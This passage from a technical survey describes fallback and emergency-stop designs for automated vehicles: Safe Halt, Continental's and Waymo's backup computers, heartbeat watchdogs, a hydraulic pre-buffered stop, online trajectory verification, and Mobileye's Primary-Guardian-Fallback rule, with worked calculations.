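1. The self-perception function combines the reports into an overall picture of what the vehicle can still do.
2. It compares this with what the current section of the route demands.
3. If the vehicle can no longer drive the route safely, the trip ends, and the function compares the remaining abilities of the main system and Safe Halt.
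4. If the main system is in better condition, it performs the minimal risk maneuver itself. If Safe Halt is, a selector switches to Safe Halt's trajectories.
5. If neither can manage the maneuver, the vehicle brakes immediately and stops where it is.
6. When the maneuver is over, Safe Halt reports this, and a remote operator can take control if there is a radio connection.

The modular software complicates the first step, because the designers wanted every component to work without information about the vehicle's current operating mode. If Safe Halt receives no new emergency paths, the planner may have failed, or the vehicle may be in a mode in which no component sends them. Safe Halt cannot distinguish these cases, so it reports neutral facts, such as when it last received a valid path and how long its calculations took, rather than declaring itself healthy or faulty. The self-perception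 function can use these facts to detect problems such as an overloaded processor.

Safe Halt uses its sensors only to check the emergency path, whereas the monitor in Kopetz's architecture checks every planned trajectory against its own model of the road. If the main system misses a pedestrian but all its components report that they are working normally, Safe Halt may never take over. Ackermann outlines a version with an added safety monitor but leaves its evaluation to later work.

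### Separate sensors

According to Ackermann, Safe Halt differs from other emergency-stop systems mainly in its consistently modular design, in which separate software services perform the individual functions. It also has its own sensors, whereas the other systems use the main system's perception or assume the worst about what other road users will do.

The sensors must be able to see at least as far as the vehicle needs to stop. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the braking distance is

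*d* = *v*² / (2*a*).

A vehicle braking from 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour) at 4 meters per second squared travels 50 meters before it stops. The UNICARagil vehicles can also drive sideways when parking, and stopping from an assumed sideways speed of 4 meters per second takes 2 meters. These are minimum distances because they exclude how far the vehicle travels while it detects an obstacle and applies the brakes.

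The chosen sensors exceed both distances. One radar at the front and one at the rear can detect objects up to 200 meters away. Four fisheye cameras and 24 ultrasonic sensors with a range of up to 4 meters cover the vehicle's immediate surroundings.

Safe Halt needs only each object's position, speed, length and width, which are much easier to determine than whether the object is a cyclist or a pedestrian. If one kind of sensor detects an object and another does not, Safe Halt treats the object as real. This reduces missed obstacles but increases false alarms. A false alarm usually just slows the vehicle, but a persistent one could keep it from ever reaching its stopping place.

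### Adapting speed to obstacles

Safe Halt can change the vehicle's speed along the path, but it cannot steer around an obstacle. Ackermann kept its abilities to a minimum to make it simpler and more robust. It processes new sensor data in six steps:

1. It discards objects beyond the current braking distance, multiplied by a safety factor.
2. It discards stationary objects that are well clear of the path.
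3. It calculates the corridor that the vehicle will occupy and checks whether any remaining object overlaps it. The corridor is wider at higher speeds and when the vehicle moves at an angle to its heading.
4. If an object is in the way, it calculates the acceleration needed to match the object's speed by the time the vehicle reaches it.
5. It adjusts the planned speeds accordingly, without exceeding the stored maximum.
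6. It converts the result into a timed trajectory, which the vehicle's motion controller can follow.

The calculation in step 4 is

*a* = (*v*² − *v*ₒ²) / (2(*s* − *s*ₒ)),

where *v* and *s* are the vehicle's speed and position along the path, and *v*ₒ and *s*ₒ are those of the object. If the vehicle is traveling at 10 meters per second and a van is parked 25 meters ahead, the result is (100 − 0) / (2 × −25) = −2 meters per second squared. The vehicle therefore has to brake moderately. A margin for the distance between vehicles is included in the object's position.

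For step 6, Safe Halt needs to know when the vehicle will reach each point. The time to reach position *s* is

*t*(*s*) = ∫ d*s* / *v*(*s*),

integrated from the vehicle's current position. Safe Halt solves this numerically for 50 points, each a tenth of a second apart, so every trajectory covers the next five seconds.

If an object ahead would require only very gentle braking, Safe Halt waits until the vehicle gets closer before reacting. If the object moves away, the vehicle can speed up again, but only at a limited rate and up to the stored maximum speed.

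Braking also has an upper limit, because a false detection could otherwise trigger a violent maneuver that destabilizes the vehicle or even rolls it over. Ackermann acknowledges that the vehicle will hit a real obstacle if avoiding it requires harder braking than the limit allows. In the example above, if the van were 10 meters away, the vehicle would have to brake at 5 meters per second squared to stop in time. With a limit of 4, it would hit the van at about 16 kilometers per hour.

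If the obstacle never moves, the vehicle waits behind it, so a van parked across the entrance to a lay-by could leave the vehicle stopped in the traffic lane even if there is room to drive around the van. Safe Halt has to report when the maneuver has ended, because other components can detect that the vehicle is stationary but not whether it has reached its intended stopping place.

### What Safe Halt shares with the main system

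The most important shared element is the emergency path. Safe Halt does not check whether the ground along this path is drivable. If the planner fails silently, the last stored path is still usable, but if it fails erratically and sends a path that leads off the edge of the road, Safe Halt may follow it. Safe Halt does make one limited check. It smooths the path between the stored points, and if the result is much longer than straight lines between them, it discards the new path and keeps the previous one.

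Safe Halt also depends on these components:

- **Position estimate:** Safe Halt uses a localization function that combines satellite signals with motion sensors. If the estimate is too poor, Safe Halt is unusable and the vehicle has to brake immediately.
- **Self-perception and selector:** Without them, Safe Halt cannot gain control.
- **Motion controller, brakes and steering:** Safe Halt only produces trajectories, and other components carry them out.

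Ackermann assumes all of these are fail-operational. Safe Halt therefore covers failures in the main system's perception and planning, but it works only if the rest of the vehicle keeps operating despite its own faults.

The main planner and the motion controller use different localization functions, which have a systematic offset between them even when both components are working. Without a correction, the emergency path would be shifted by the same amount, which could matter next to a curb or a row of parked cars. The planner therefore includes the data needed for the correction in each path.

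Safe Halt does not necessarily run on a separate computer either. It may share hardware, an operating system and a network with other functions. The main requirement is that it can run on at least one control unit in the vehicle architecture's middle layer, which carries out planned movements.

Adding a fallback can also create hazards. Planning an emergency path ten times per second takes computing power, and if the computer is overloaded, normal trajectories may arrive late. The handover is also risky because Safe Halt plans independently. Its first trajectory may not match the one the vehicle was following, which would cause a sudden jump in the motion controller's input. Developers have to show that this jump cannot make the vehicle unstable or cause a collision.

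### What the tests showed

The test program used simulation, real control hardware and the prototype vehicles. It measured how regularly Safe Halt produced trajectories and how far these deviated from the stored path. In other test runs, objects, including a BMW i3, were placed in the vehicle's way. In one, an object was removed after the vehicle had stopped, and the vehicle then continued to the intended stopping place.

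Ackermann concludes that Safe Halt meets its specification and is highly effective. Ackermann measures effectiveness by the number of fault combinations in which Safe Halt keeps the vehicle safe. This count is useful for comparing designs, but it does not show how often the fallback would succeed in practice, because some faults are much more common than others.

The specification also leaves important values open, including the acceptable rates of missed obstacles and false alarms. Checking those rates would require extensive testing in real traffic. The project limited its operating conditions to daylight and excluded rain, snow and fog from the test environment. In addition, the emergency-path planner did not yet fully meet three of its requirements:

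- to end the path at the best stopping place for the situation
- to keep the path within view of Safe Halt's sensors as far as possible
- to respect the physical limits of the vehicle's steering and acceleration

The second matters most for the fallback's independence, because Safe Halt can't protect the vehicle on a stretch of path that its sensors don't cover. Ackermann recommends validating the concept on public roads.

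### Continental's fallback in the airbag controller

Safe Halt was designed for vehicles with plenty of room for extra equipment. Carmakers have less space and tighter budgets, so it makes sense for them to reuse a computer that the car already has. Continental's press release *Just in Case* (2018) describes such a fallback. The main driving computer is the Assisted & Automated Driving Control Unit, and the fallback is the Safety Domain Control Unit, which also serves as the airbag controller.

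An airbag controller has to work during a crash, even if the crash disconnects the car's battery, so it has an energy reserve and sits in a protected part of the car. Both features are useful in a fallback, which may have to act just after a power failure or a collision.

However, the energy reserve may not be enough on its own. An ordinary airbag controller needs its reserve only for the moments around a crash, whereas a stop from highway speed can take ten seconds or more. Continental does not give the size of the reserve. Keeping the controller running also helps little if the brakes and steering have lost power, and the release does not explain how they would be powered. Combining the two functions also means that one defect in the unit could disable both the airbags and the fallback.

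In Continental's design, the car drives to the breakdown lane and stops if the driver does not respond to a request to take over. If the breakdown lane is missing or blocked, the car stops in its own lane with its hazard lights on or continues slowly until it finds a suitable place. The fallback's response also depends on how serious the fault is. But Continental does not say which sensors the fallback uses, and without a view of the road the fallback could hardly detect whether the breakdown lane is free.

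### How the two computers monitor each other

In Continental's design, each computer checks itself and whether the other is available and working properly. If either can no longer control the car or perform a safe stop, the other stops the car. The main computer therefore ends the trip if the fallback fails, as in Kopetz's architecture. This is an advantage over a fallback that nobody checks until it is needed.

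Mutual monitoring works well when one computer stops sending signals or detects its own fault, but it is less conclusive when the two computers produce conflicting results. If the main computer calculates that the lane is clear and the fallback calculates that it is blocked, each may classify the other as faulty. The same can happen if the cable between them breaks, because each stops receiving signals from the other. Both might then try to stop the car at the same time, one by pulling over and the other by braking in its lane.

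When the computers conflict, a separate selector like Kopetz's can decide which one has priority. Continental mentions software that manages faults and checks whether signals are consistent, but does not explain which computer has priority.

The company calls the fallback "completely independent" of the main computer. The two are separate units, and the fallback has its own automation software designed for the stopping maneuver. But both come from the same supplier, and the release does not specify whether they share sensors, wiring or a channel for software updates.

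Continental reported in 2018 that it was already using the architecture for Cruising Chauffeur, its own function for automated freeway driving. But it named no carmaker, car model or production date, so the release is not evidence that the unit reached production.

### Kodiak's and Waymo's backup computers

Kodiak, an American developer of self-driving trucks, has a dedicated safety computer called the Actuation Control Engine. When the company announced its sixth-generation truck in January 2024, it said this computer was custom-designed to guide the truck out of traffic and to a safe stop after a critical failure. The truck also has backup braking and steering. To pull over, the computer needs data on whether the shoulder is clear, and Kodiak did not explain in the announcement how much of that data the computer can get without the main system.

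Waymo, which operates robotaxis, describes a similar arrangement in its 2021 safety report. A second computer runs constantly in the background and is meant to bring the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. The car also has a second braking system, duplicate steering motors with separate controllers, and independent power sources for its critical driving systems. Separate collision-avoidance systems scan the road ahead of and behind the car.

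These descriptions give more detail about hardware than about software. Waymo does not explain in them whether the second computer runs the same learned models as the first, whether it uses the same sensors, or how it recognizes an erratic failure. These details determine how much protection the second computer provides, since a copy of the main software would tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Heartbeat monitoring

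A frozen computer cannot report that it has frozen. Engineers therefore often program a computer to send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to a second computer. The second computer runs a timer, called a watchdog, that restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer runs out, the second computer treats the silence as a fault and takes action.

Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, describe a prototype with two computers from a project on remotely driven wheelchairs. The main one is a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive general-purpose computer that processes camera images and receives commands from a remote operator. The other is an ESP32 microcontroller, which drives the motors and acts as the safety controller. It runs a single program loop, with no file system or network software, so less can go wrong.

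The heartbeat is specified to work like this:

1. The main computer sends a heartbeat to the safety controller every 100 milliseconds, or ten times per second. The messages on this link contain a sequence number, the time, the desired speed and turning rate, and a checksum for detecting transmission errors.
2. The safety controller discards any message whose sequence number is not higher than the last one, so that it does not act on duplicate or out-of-order commands.
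3. Each valid message restarts the timer.
4. After 500 milliseconds without a valid message, which corresponds to five missed heartbeats, the safety controller sets the drive to neutral.
5. After another 1,000 milliseconds, it applies the brake.
6. The wheelchair stays still until the operator starts a new session and releases and re-engages a control that has to be held down while driving. This prevents it from moving off unexpectedly when the connection returns.

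A short timeout allows a quick reaction but may stop the vehicle because of a brief signal delay. The design allowed for three to five missed heartbeats, and Chandra and colleagues chose five so that the same deadline would apply to missing heartbeats and outdated commands.

The acceptable delay depends on the vehicle's speed. The wheelchair is meant to travel at less than 2 kilometers per hour, so it would move no more than 28 centimeters before the drive went into neutral and 83 centimeters before the brake came on. A car at 108 kilometers per hour would travel 15 and 45 meters in the same times, so it would need a much shorter timeout and a fallback that could steer as well as brake.

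### What a heartbeat cannot detect

A heartbeat shows that the program sending it is still running, but not that the program's commands are sensible. A main computer that misclassifies a wall as open floor can still send valid messages ten times per second. Heartbeats therefore detect silent failures much better than erratic ones, and a design that relies on them also needs a monitor to check the content of the commands.

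A sensor can also fail while the computer's heartbeat continues. During one test on rough ground, vibration loosened the wiring of the prototype's inertial sensor, which measures tilt and movement. The sensor delivered only 41 of 100 expected readings, with a gap of 2.06 seconds, while the camera and laser scanner kept working. To detect such failures, Chandra and colleagues specify a separate check on how often each sensor delivers data, but they have not built it yet.

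The safety controller also needs monitoring, because if it crashes, nothing counts the missing heartbeats. The team proposes an external watchdog and a motor circuit that stays off unless the safety controller actively switches it on. A crash would then normally cut off the motors. But if the controller's output gets stuck in the "on" position, the motors could keep running, and the team lists this as an unsolved problem. The prototype's emergency-stop button doesn't solve it either, because the button sends a signal to the same safety controller instead of cutting the power directly.

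Chandra and colleagues state that the two computers share power and wiring. A surge when the motors start could therefore disrupt both. The team plans to use separate power supplies in a later version. The laser scanner, cameras and inertial sensor all feed the main computer. If it freezes, the safety controller can still stop the wheelchair but receives no data about the surroundings.

So far, the team has collected data on a small test chassis with hobby motors, not on a commercial wheelchair. It measured how the sensors performed, but the watchdog and the other fault responses still need to be implemented or tested by fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause failures. The prototype is therefore better evidence of how to specify a heartbeat than of how well one works.

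### What each design separates and shares

Shared parts are especially important because even a small proportion of common-cause failures can outweigh all the independent ones, as the calculation for Kopetz's architecture showed. The table separates known dependencies from missing information because a part that a company does not mention may or may not be shared.

| Design | Separate from the main system | Known to be shared | Open or undisclosed |
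|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Halt | Obstacle sensors, collision checking and speed planning | Emergency path, position estimate, selector, motion controller, brakes and steering; possibly computer and network | Creep speed; rates of missed obstacles and false alarms |
| Continental's Safety Domain Control Unit | Control unit, stopping software, energy reserve and protected location | Supplier; hardware with the airbag function | Sensors, power for brakes and steering, priority in a conflict, use in production |
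| Kodiak's Actuation Control Engine | Safety computer; backup brakes and steering | Not stated | Sensors, and what the computer can do without the main system |
| Waymo's backup computer | Computer; second braking system, steering controllers and power sources | Not stated | Sensors and software of the backup computer, detection of erratic failures |
| Wheelchair prototype | Microcontroller and its simple control program | Power and wiring; sensors reach the safety controller only through the main computer | Performance of the watchdog, which is untested |

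## Stops prepared before a failure occurs

Safe Halt and the other fallbacks described above need electricity and a working computer after the main system has failed. A lightning strike or an electromagnetic pulse could disable every computer in the car at once, even if engineers have carefully separated them. A pre-buffered maneuver can help in such cases because the car computes and stores the stop while everything still works.

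*General Fail-Safe Emergency Stopping for Highly Automated Vehicles* (Beyerer, Doll and colleagues, 2019) presents an emergency stop that uses only hydraulic and mechanical parts once a failure has occurred. *Realtime Global Optimization of a Fail-Safe Emergency Stop Maneuver* (Duerr, Ziehn and colleagues, 2020) describes the planning program that prepares the stop. The system is a last resort for electrical and electronic failures. It does not cover mechanical failures, such as a damaged brake.

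### A hydraulic stop that needs no electronics

The system has four main parts:

- **Accumulator:** a cylinder with a piston that stores hydraulic fluid under pressure.
- **Lock valve:** a valve that holds the pressure back during normal driving and opens if its control signal stops.
- **Pressure valve:** an adjustable valve that determines how hard the car will brake. If the power fails, it stays in its current position.
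- **Watchdog:** a mechanism that sends a continuous signal to the lock valve for as long as the electronics are working.

When the electronics fail, the watchdog signal stops and the lock valve opens. Fluid flows from the accumulator through the pressure valve to the brake master cylinder, which supplies the ordinary brakes. The car then brakes with constant force until it stops. The loss of the signal triggers the braking directly, so no component has to detect the failure and send a command.

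The pressure valve has a range of settings because braking as hard as possible is not always safest. Duerr and colleagues put the range at 1 to 9 meters per second squared in their reference values. A design that always used full braking would be simpler, and full braking is usually the safest response in slow city traffic on a dry road. Elsewhere, it endangers the traffic behind and could make the tires lose their grip on a wet road or leave the car on a railroad crossing that it would have cleared with gentler braking.

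The car also has to go in a predictable direction. The design calls for a mechanism that holds the steering wheel at its current angle with moderate force, so that a human could still turn it. The car then follows a circular arc, or a straight line if the wheel was centered.

### Choosing the braking force

Every 0.25 seconds, a planning program selects the braking force for the next interval. If nothing fails, the pressure valve moves to its new setting and the brakes stay off. If the electronics fail, the car brakes with whatever setting the valve has at that moment.

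Suppose the car is traveling at speed *v* and fails at time *t*<sub>f</sub>, measured from the start of the interval. If it then brakes with deceleration *a*, it stops at time

*t*<sub>stop</sub> = *t*<sub>f</sub> + *v*/*a*

and at distance

*s*<sub>stop</sub> = *v* *t*<sub>f</sub> + *v*²/(2*a*).

A car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour) and braking at 4 meters per second squared stops in 30/4 = 7.5 seconds, over 900/8 = 112.5 meters. The failure can happen at any point in the 0.25-second interval, and a car that fails at the end has already traveled another 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 meters. The stopping point therefore lies between 112.5 and 120 meters ahead of the car's position at the start of the interval.

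The planner handles this uncertainty by averaging over all possible failure times. It starts with a risk map *W*(*t*, *s*), which gives a penalty for being at distance *s* along the path at time *t*. The penalty is high where another car is likely to be, or where the car should not stop. For one failure time and one setting, the total penalty *P* is the sum of the penalties along the resulting maneuver:

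*P*(*t*<sub>f</sub>, *a*) = ∫ *W*(*t*, *s*(*t*)) d*t*.

If the interval has length *T* and every failure time within it is equally likely, the expected penalty is

*E*(*a*) = (1/*T*) ∫ *P*(*t*<sub>f</sub>, *a*) d*t*<sub>f</sub>, with *t*<sub>f</sub> running from 0 to *T*.

The planner chooses the setting with the lowest expected penalty. It does not need an estimate of how likely a failure is, because the setting only matters if one occurs.

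For example, suppose a railroad track lies between 115 and 118 meters ahead. With a setting of 4, the front of the car would stop on the track for 40% of possible failure times, because the track covers 3 of the 7.5 meters in the stopping range. A setting of 5 would stop the car after 90 to 97.5 meters, well short of the track. But harder braking also raises the risk of a rear-end collision if another car is following closely, so the planner has to account for both risks.

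Calculating the risk of every possible maneuver separately would take too long on a small computer. Duerr and colleagues therefore first compute running totals of the risk along the path. The risk between any two positions is then the later total minus the earlier one. This takes about an eighth of the computing time of the direct calculation, and the results agree within numerical tolerance.

The planner is fast partly because it chooses only one number. Planning a complete path to a stopping place is much harder. *Safe Stop Trajectory Planning for Highly Automated Vehicles* formulates that task as an optimal control problem, but its dynamic programming solution is too slow to use while driving.

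### Failures while the valve is moving

With the reference values, the valve takes 0.08 seconds to move across its full range of settings, which is 32% of the planning interval. If the electronics fail while the valve is moving, it stops partway and the car brakes with an intermediate force.

In the highway example, moving the valve from 4 to 6 meters per second squared takes 0.02 seconds. A car that fails at the start of the change stops after 112.5 meters, while one that fails at the end stops after about 76 meters, even though it failed later. The planner therefore includes these intermediate maneuvers in the average.

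An electronics failure while the brake valve is changing settings is most dangerous when the planner is switching from stopping before a hazard to stopping beyond it. Suppose the same car is 60 meters from a railroad track 5 meters wide. If the electronics fail during the current interval, full braking at 9 meters per second squared will stop the car within 50 to 57.5 meters, depending on when they fail. If they fail during the next interval, full braking may be too late to stop it before the track. The planner therefore selects a setting of 6, which lets the car cross the track before stopping. But if the electronics fail while the valve is moving from 9 to 6, the car may stop on the track.

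To prevent this, Beyerer and colleagues add a second fluid path that bypasses the pressure valve and applies a constant force, such as full braking. A switch valve selects this path while the pressure valve is moving through a dangerous range. In the example, the car would stop before the track if it failed during the change and beyond the track if it failed afterward. The extra planning raises the computing time on a Raspberry Pi from about 30 to 120 milliseconds, which still fits within the interval.

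### Braking without seeing

The hydraulic stop needs none of the car's computers, networks or power supplies after a failure, but it depends on nearly all of them beforehand. The planner takes its risk map from the main system's perception and predictions, so an error in either carries over into the valve setting.

If the main system misses a stationary car 90 meters ahead, for example, the planner may select the gentle setting of 4 because the road appears clear. If the electronics then fail, the car will hit the obstacle at about 48 kilometers per hour. Full braking would have stopped it after 50 meters.

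Even a correct setting can become outdated. The stop in the highway example lasts 7.5 seconds, and a vehicle that changes lanes during that time may end up directly in front of the braking car. Safe Halt could respond because it has its own sensors, but the hydraulic system cannot. A stored stop can therefore fail even if every part works as designed, which is one reason to treat the 85% success rate in Drago and colleagues' model as an assumption.

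Because the steering angle is fixed, the car also cannot follow a change in the road's curvature. If a straight road begins to bend with a radius of 1,000 meters just as the car fails, the car will be about 6.3 meters off course after 112.5 meters, which is nearly two lane widths. Full braking would reduce the error to about 1.3 meters, so the planner may have to brake hard on a bend even when a gentle stop would be better for the traffic behind.

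The watchdog, like the heartbeat in the wheelchair prototype, detects only a loss of signal. The lock valve therefore stays closed if the electronics keep running but produce dangerous commands.

### How far the hydraulic system has been tested

Beyerer and colleagues installed the hydraulic parts in a Volkswagen Golf and made 70 braking runs from about 30, 50 and 70 kilometers per hour. They switched off the anti-lock brakes and stability control because neither would work after a complete electrical failure. Runs with the same speed and setting differed by less than 6 meters. This variation is small enough for the planner to use the results, but it adds to the uncertainty about when the car will fail.

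The team had not yet built the steering lock, so drivers held the wheel in place during separate steering tests. In 36 runs at up to 80 kilometers per hour, the standard deviation of the car's sideways position was just under 1 meter after 90 meters. The highway stop in the example is faster and longer than any of these tests.

The researchers tested the planner in simulated traffic. In one scenario, a car was about to turn left across oncoming traffic, with another car close behind it. On the straight approach, the planner chose gentle braking. Once the car started to turn, gentle braking would have left it in the path of an oncoming vehicle, so the planner switched to full braking. One step later, it found a setting that would carry the car across the opposite lanes to a safe place.

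These scenarios show that the planner can respond sensibly, but not how many crashes it would prevent. Beyerer and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept and say that measuring the benefit would require realistic models of how other drivers react.

### Driving only while a safe stop is available

The hydraulic planner chooses the best stop that the current situation allows. If the main system has already driven the car into a position with no safe maneuver left, the planner has only bad settings to choose from. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff, 2020) addresses this by letting the car follow a new plan from the main system only if a verified safe maneuver remains available at the end of it. Under Sha's similar rule, the Simplex architecture accepts a command only if the simple controller could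 still recover afterward.

Each planning cycle works as follows:

1. The main system proposes a trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. Any planner can do this, including a learned one.
2. A prediction program calculates every area that other road users could legally occupy over the next few seconds.
3. The verification software finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car could still avoid all these areas.
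4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. It prefers braking, but the car can also swerve into an adjacent lane if braking is not enough.
5. If this succeeds, the car may drive the first part of the proposed trajectory, with the fail-safe trajectory attached to the end.
6. If it does not succeed, the car keeps following its previous verified plan, including the fail-safe trajectory at the end of that plan if necessary.

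The third step depends on how much distance the car needs. If the vehicle in front can brake at least as hard as the car, the safe distance is

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) − *v*<sub>b</sub>²/(2*a*<sub>b</sub>) + *vδ*,

where *v* and *a* are the car's speed and deceleration, *v*<sub>b</sub> and *a*<sub>b</sub> are those of the vehicle in front, and *δ* is the car's reaction time. Suppose the car is traveling at 15 meters per second toward a parked van, can brake at 5 meters per second squared and takes 0.3 seconds to react. It needs 22.5 + 4.5 = 27 meters. If the van is 57 meters away, the car can follow its proposed trajectory for another 30 meters, or two seconds, before it has to brake.

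The method can work in dense traffic because the car only needs the first part of the proposed trajectory to be safe, and it will usually have a new verified plan before that part ends. Over a long period, other vehicles could legally go almost anywhere, so a check of the whole trajectory would often reject it.

The proof that the car stays safe is by induction. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe, and stays there until it verifies a plan that ends safely. After that, it either verifies another such plan or completes the old one, so it always has a safe option.

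### Tests on a track and in recorded traffic

The researchers carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and report that the car remained safe in all of them. In one, they gave the car a planner that chose random speeds and made it weave from side to side. The car accelerated toward a foam dummy car, and the verification software let it continue until the last safe moment, then stopped it just in front of the dummy. In other experiments, the car swerved onto the shoulder to avoid a simulated vehicle that had cut in, and changed lanes to avoid a foam pedestrian with simulated movements.

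The researchers also examined how often the software would intervene in normal traffic. They recorded four drives by a human along a 17-kilometer route near Munich and ran the verification software on the data afterward. The drive with the most interventions had 6,157 checks, of which 101 (1.64%) failed. The researchers reviewed each case:

| Reason the check failed | Number | Justified, according to the researchers |
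|---|---|---|
| Driver was too close to the vehicle in front | 26 | Yes |
| Model of the surroundings was too uncertain | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction did not include right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Software failed to find a safe trajectory that existed | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The largest group should be the easiest to reduce, because it arises when the software has no right-of-way rules and must assume that an oncoming vehicle may turn across the car's path at any time. The software failures are less serious than they appear, because the car would still have its previous verified plan. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%.

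The results are encouraging, but a human drove the car in this traffic while the software only analyzed the driving. A learned planner might follow other vehicles at different distances or take different risks, which would change the number of interventions. The classification is also debatable, because a passenger might regard braking because of an uncertain model as a false alarm if the road turns out to be clear.

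*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applies formal verification to urban traffic. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich, Althoff says that simulations of everyday traffic showed no loss of driving performance.

### What the guarantee assumes

Pek and colleagues call their goal *legal safety*, meaning that the car must never cause an accident as long as other road users obey traffic rules. This is weaker than a guarantee that the car will never crash. For example, the news site Inverse notes that legal safety does not cover someone deliberately driving into traffic. Pek and Althoff say that their prediction program can adjust to individual violations but cannot allow for every possible violation in advance, because the car could then hardly move.

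The guarantee also depends on the limits engineers assume for other people's movements. In the BMW experiments, the prediction program used a maximum pedestrian speed of 2 meters per second, which someone sprinting across the road would exceed. Engineers could raise the limit, but the car would then have to drive more cautiously near every sidewalk.

The software also ignores vehicles behind the car when the car stays in its lane, because the law requires them to keep a safe distance. A fail-safe trajectory may therefore involve hard braking in front of a tailgating truck. The truck driver would be at fault in a collision, but the car's passengers could still be injured. The hydraulic planner includes following vehicles in its risk map and may brake more gently to avoid such a collision.

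The hydraulic planner minimizes expected risk, so it always produces a setting, even if the best one is still dangerous. Pek and Althoff's software checks each plan against the worst case that traffic law allows and rejects any plan that fails. This check gives a firmer guarantee, but only if its assumptions hold.

Both approaches rely on good perception. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they enter its sensors' field of view. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) lists correct recognition of all objects as the first requirement for a safe trajectory. Neither approach can protect a pedestrian the car has not detected, and the same is true of a monitor that shares the main system's perception.

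A fail-safe trajectory also needs more working equipment than the hydraulic stop. If the planner stops sending trajectories, the car can in principle follow the last verified one without any new perception. That trajectory would already be stored and would allow for every legal movement of the road users the car had detected. But the car would still need a working motion controller, steering and brakes, and the BMW experiments did not test what happens when the electronics fail.

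*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) applies the same idea to a main system with several behavior components. Each component must supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal one, and a separate verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids collisions under worst-case assumptions. Because the same component plans both the normal drive and the emergency stop, the verifier is the main protection against an error that affects both.

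## Learned driving systems paired with a second driving system

Pek and Althoff's verification software accepts plans from any planner, including a learned one. This is useful because some developers now favor *end-to-end* driving, in which a neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. In older driving software, one program detects objects, another predicts how they will move, and a third plans the path. Engineers can test each program separately, for example by checking whether the detection program found a pedestrian. An end-to-end network may not produce a list of pedestrians, so if the car drives too close to one, engineers can't easily tell whether the network missed the person or misjudged the gap.

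This difficulty has renewed interest in a second system that can catch the learned system's mistakes. The second system often does more than a dedicated stopping module like Safe Halt. Mobileye's can take over the driving, NVIDIA's runs alongside the learned system throughout the trip, and the one in Zoox's robotaxis can reject a planned path.

### Mobileye's case against a single network

In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, argue that a network trained to imitate drivers learns what is common rather than what is correct. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so the training data contain mostly rolling stops.

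Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz also use a simplified mathematical model to compare two ways of combining sensors. Engineers can feed camera, radar and lidar (laser scanner) data into one large network, or train a separate system for each sensor and combine the answers. In the model, the correct answer *y* is either +1 or −1, and each sensor's information gives the wrong answer with a small probability *ε*. The radar and lidar signals are easy to interpret. The camera signal is the product of three numbers, each of which looks like a coin toss on its own, so a network needs a long time *T* to learn it.

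A single network soon learns to use the radar and lidar. Its error is then about *ε*, because it has to guess when the two disagree. The camera could improve the answer mainly in those cases, which are rare. According to the theorem, the network's error stays at *ε* for about *T*/*ε*, where *T* is the time needed to train the camera system alone. If *ε* is 1 in 1,000, that is a thousand times as long as *T*. Training the systems separately and taking a majority vote easily reaches an error of order *ε*².

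The model shows that a single network can fail to benefit from a good sensor, but not how often this happens in real driving networks. Mobileye also has a commercial interest in the argument, since it sells a system made of separate components. Its architecture still includes an end-to-end output as one redundant component, though the company does not expect that output to be very reliable by itself.

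*SafetyNet* (2021), an earlier design, provides some evidence that a second layer helps. It pairs a learned planner with a fallback layer that substitutes its own trajectory if, for example, the learned one would leave the drivable surface or hit an obstacle. In simulation, *SafetyNet* reports 95% fewer collisions and 40% fewer close calls with the layer switched on, but passive behavior, in which the car drives more cautiously than it should, rose by 29.5%.

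### The Primary, Guardian and Fallback rule

A majority vote works well for yes-or-no decisions. If the camera and radar systems both output a brake command and the lidar system does not, the car brakes. But three systems that each predict the shape of the lane may produce three different curves, so none has a majority.

Mobileye describes its Primary, Guardian and Fallback (PGF) rule as a way to choose between the trajectories of two complete self-driving systems, the Primary and the Fallback. The Guardian only judges whether the Primary's trajectory is valid. If it is, the car follows it. Otherwise, the car follows the Fallback's trajectory.

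The Primary corresponds to the main system in Kopetz's architecture and the Guardian to the monitor. But Kopetz's monitor checks both trajectories, while the Guardian checks only the Primary's. The table shows every combination of right and wrong answers.

| Primary | Guardian | Fallback | Car follows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (accepts) | Right | Primary | Right |
| Right | Right (accepts) | Wrong | Primary | Right |
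| Right | Wrong (rejects) | Right | Fallback | Right |
| Right | Wrong (rejects) | Wrong | Fallback | **Wrong** |
| Wrong | Right (rejects) | Right | Fallback | Right |
| Wrong | Right (rejects) | Wrong | Fallback | **Wrong** |
| Wrong | Wrong (accepts) | Right | Primary | **Wrong** |
| Wrong | Wrong (accepts) | Wrong | Primary | **Wrong** |

The car goes wrong only if at least two of the three systems do, just as with a majority vote. If each system errs with probability *ε* and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrong result is

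3*ε*²(1 − *ε*) + *ε*³ = 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³.

With *ε* = 1/1,000, this is about 3 in a million, more than 300 times better than any of the systems alone.

The improvement depends heavily on the systems making their errors independently. Suppose that 1 case in 100,000, perhaps an oddly shaped vehicle in low sun, causes all three systems to err. This adds 10 errors per million cases, for a total of about 13. Each system still errs once in 1,000 cases, and only 1% of its errors are shared. But as with shared hardware failures, the shared errors dominate, making up about three-quarters of the total.

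### What Mobileye claims and what supports it

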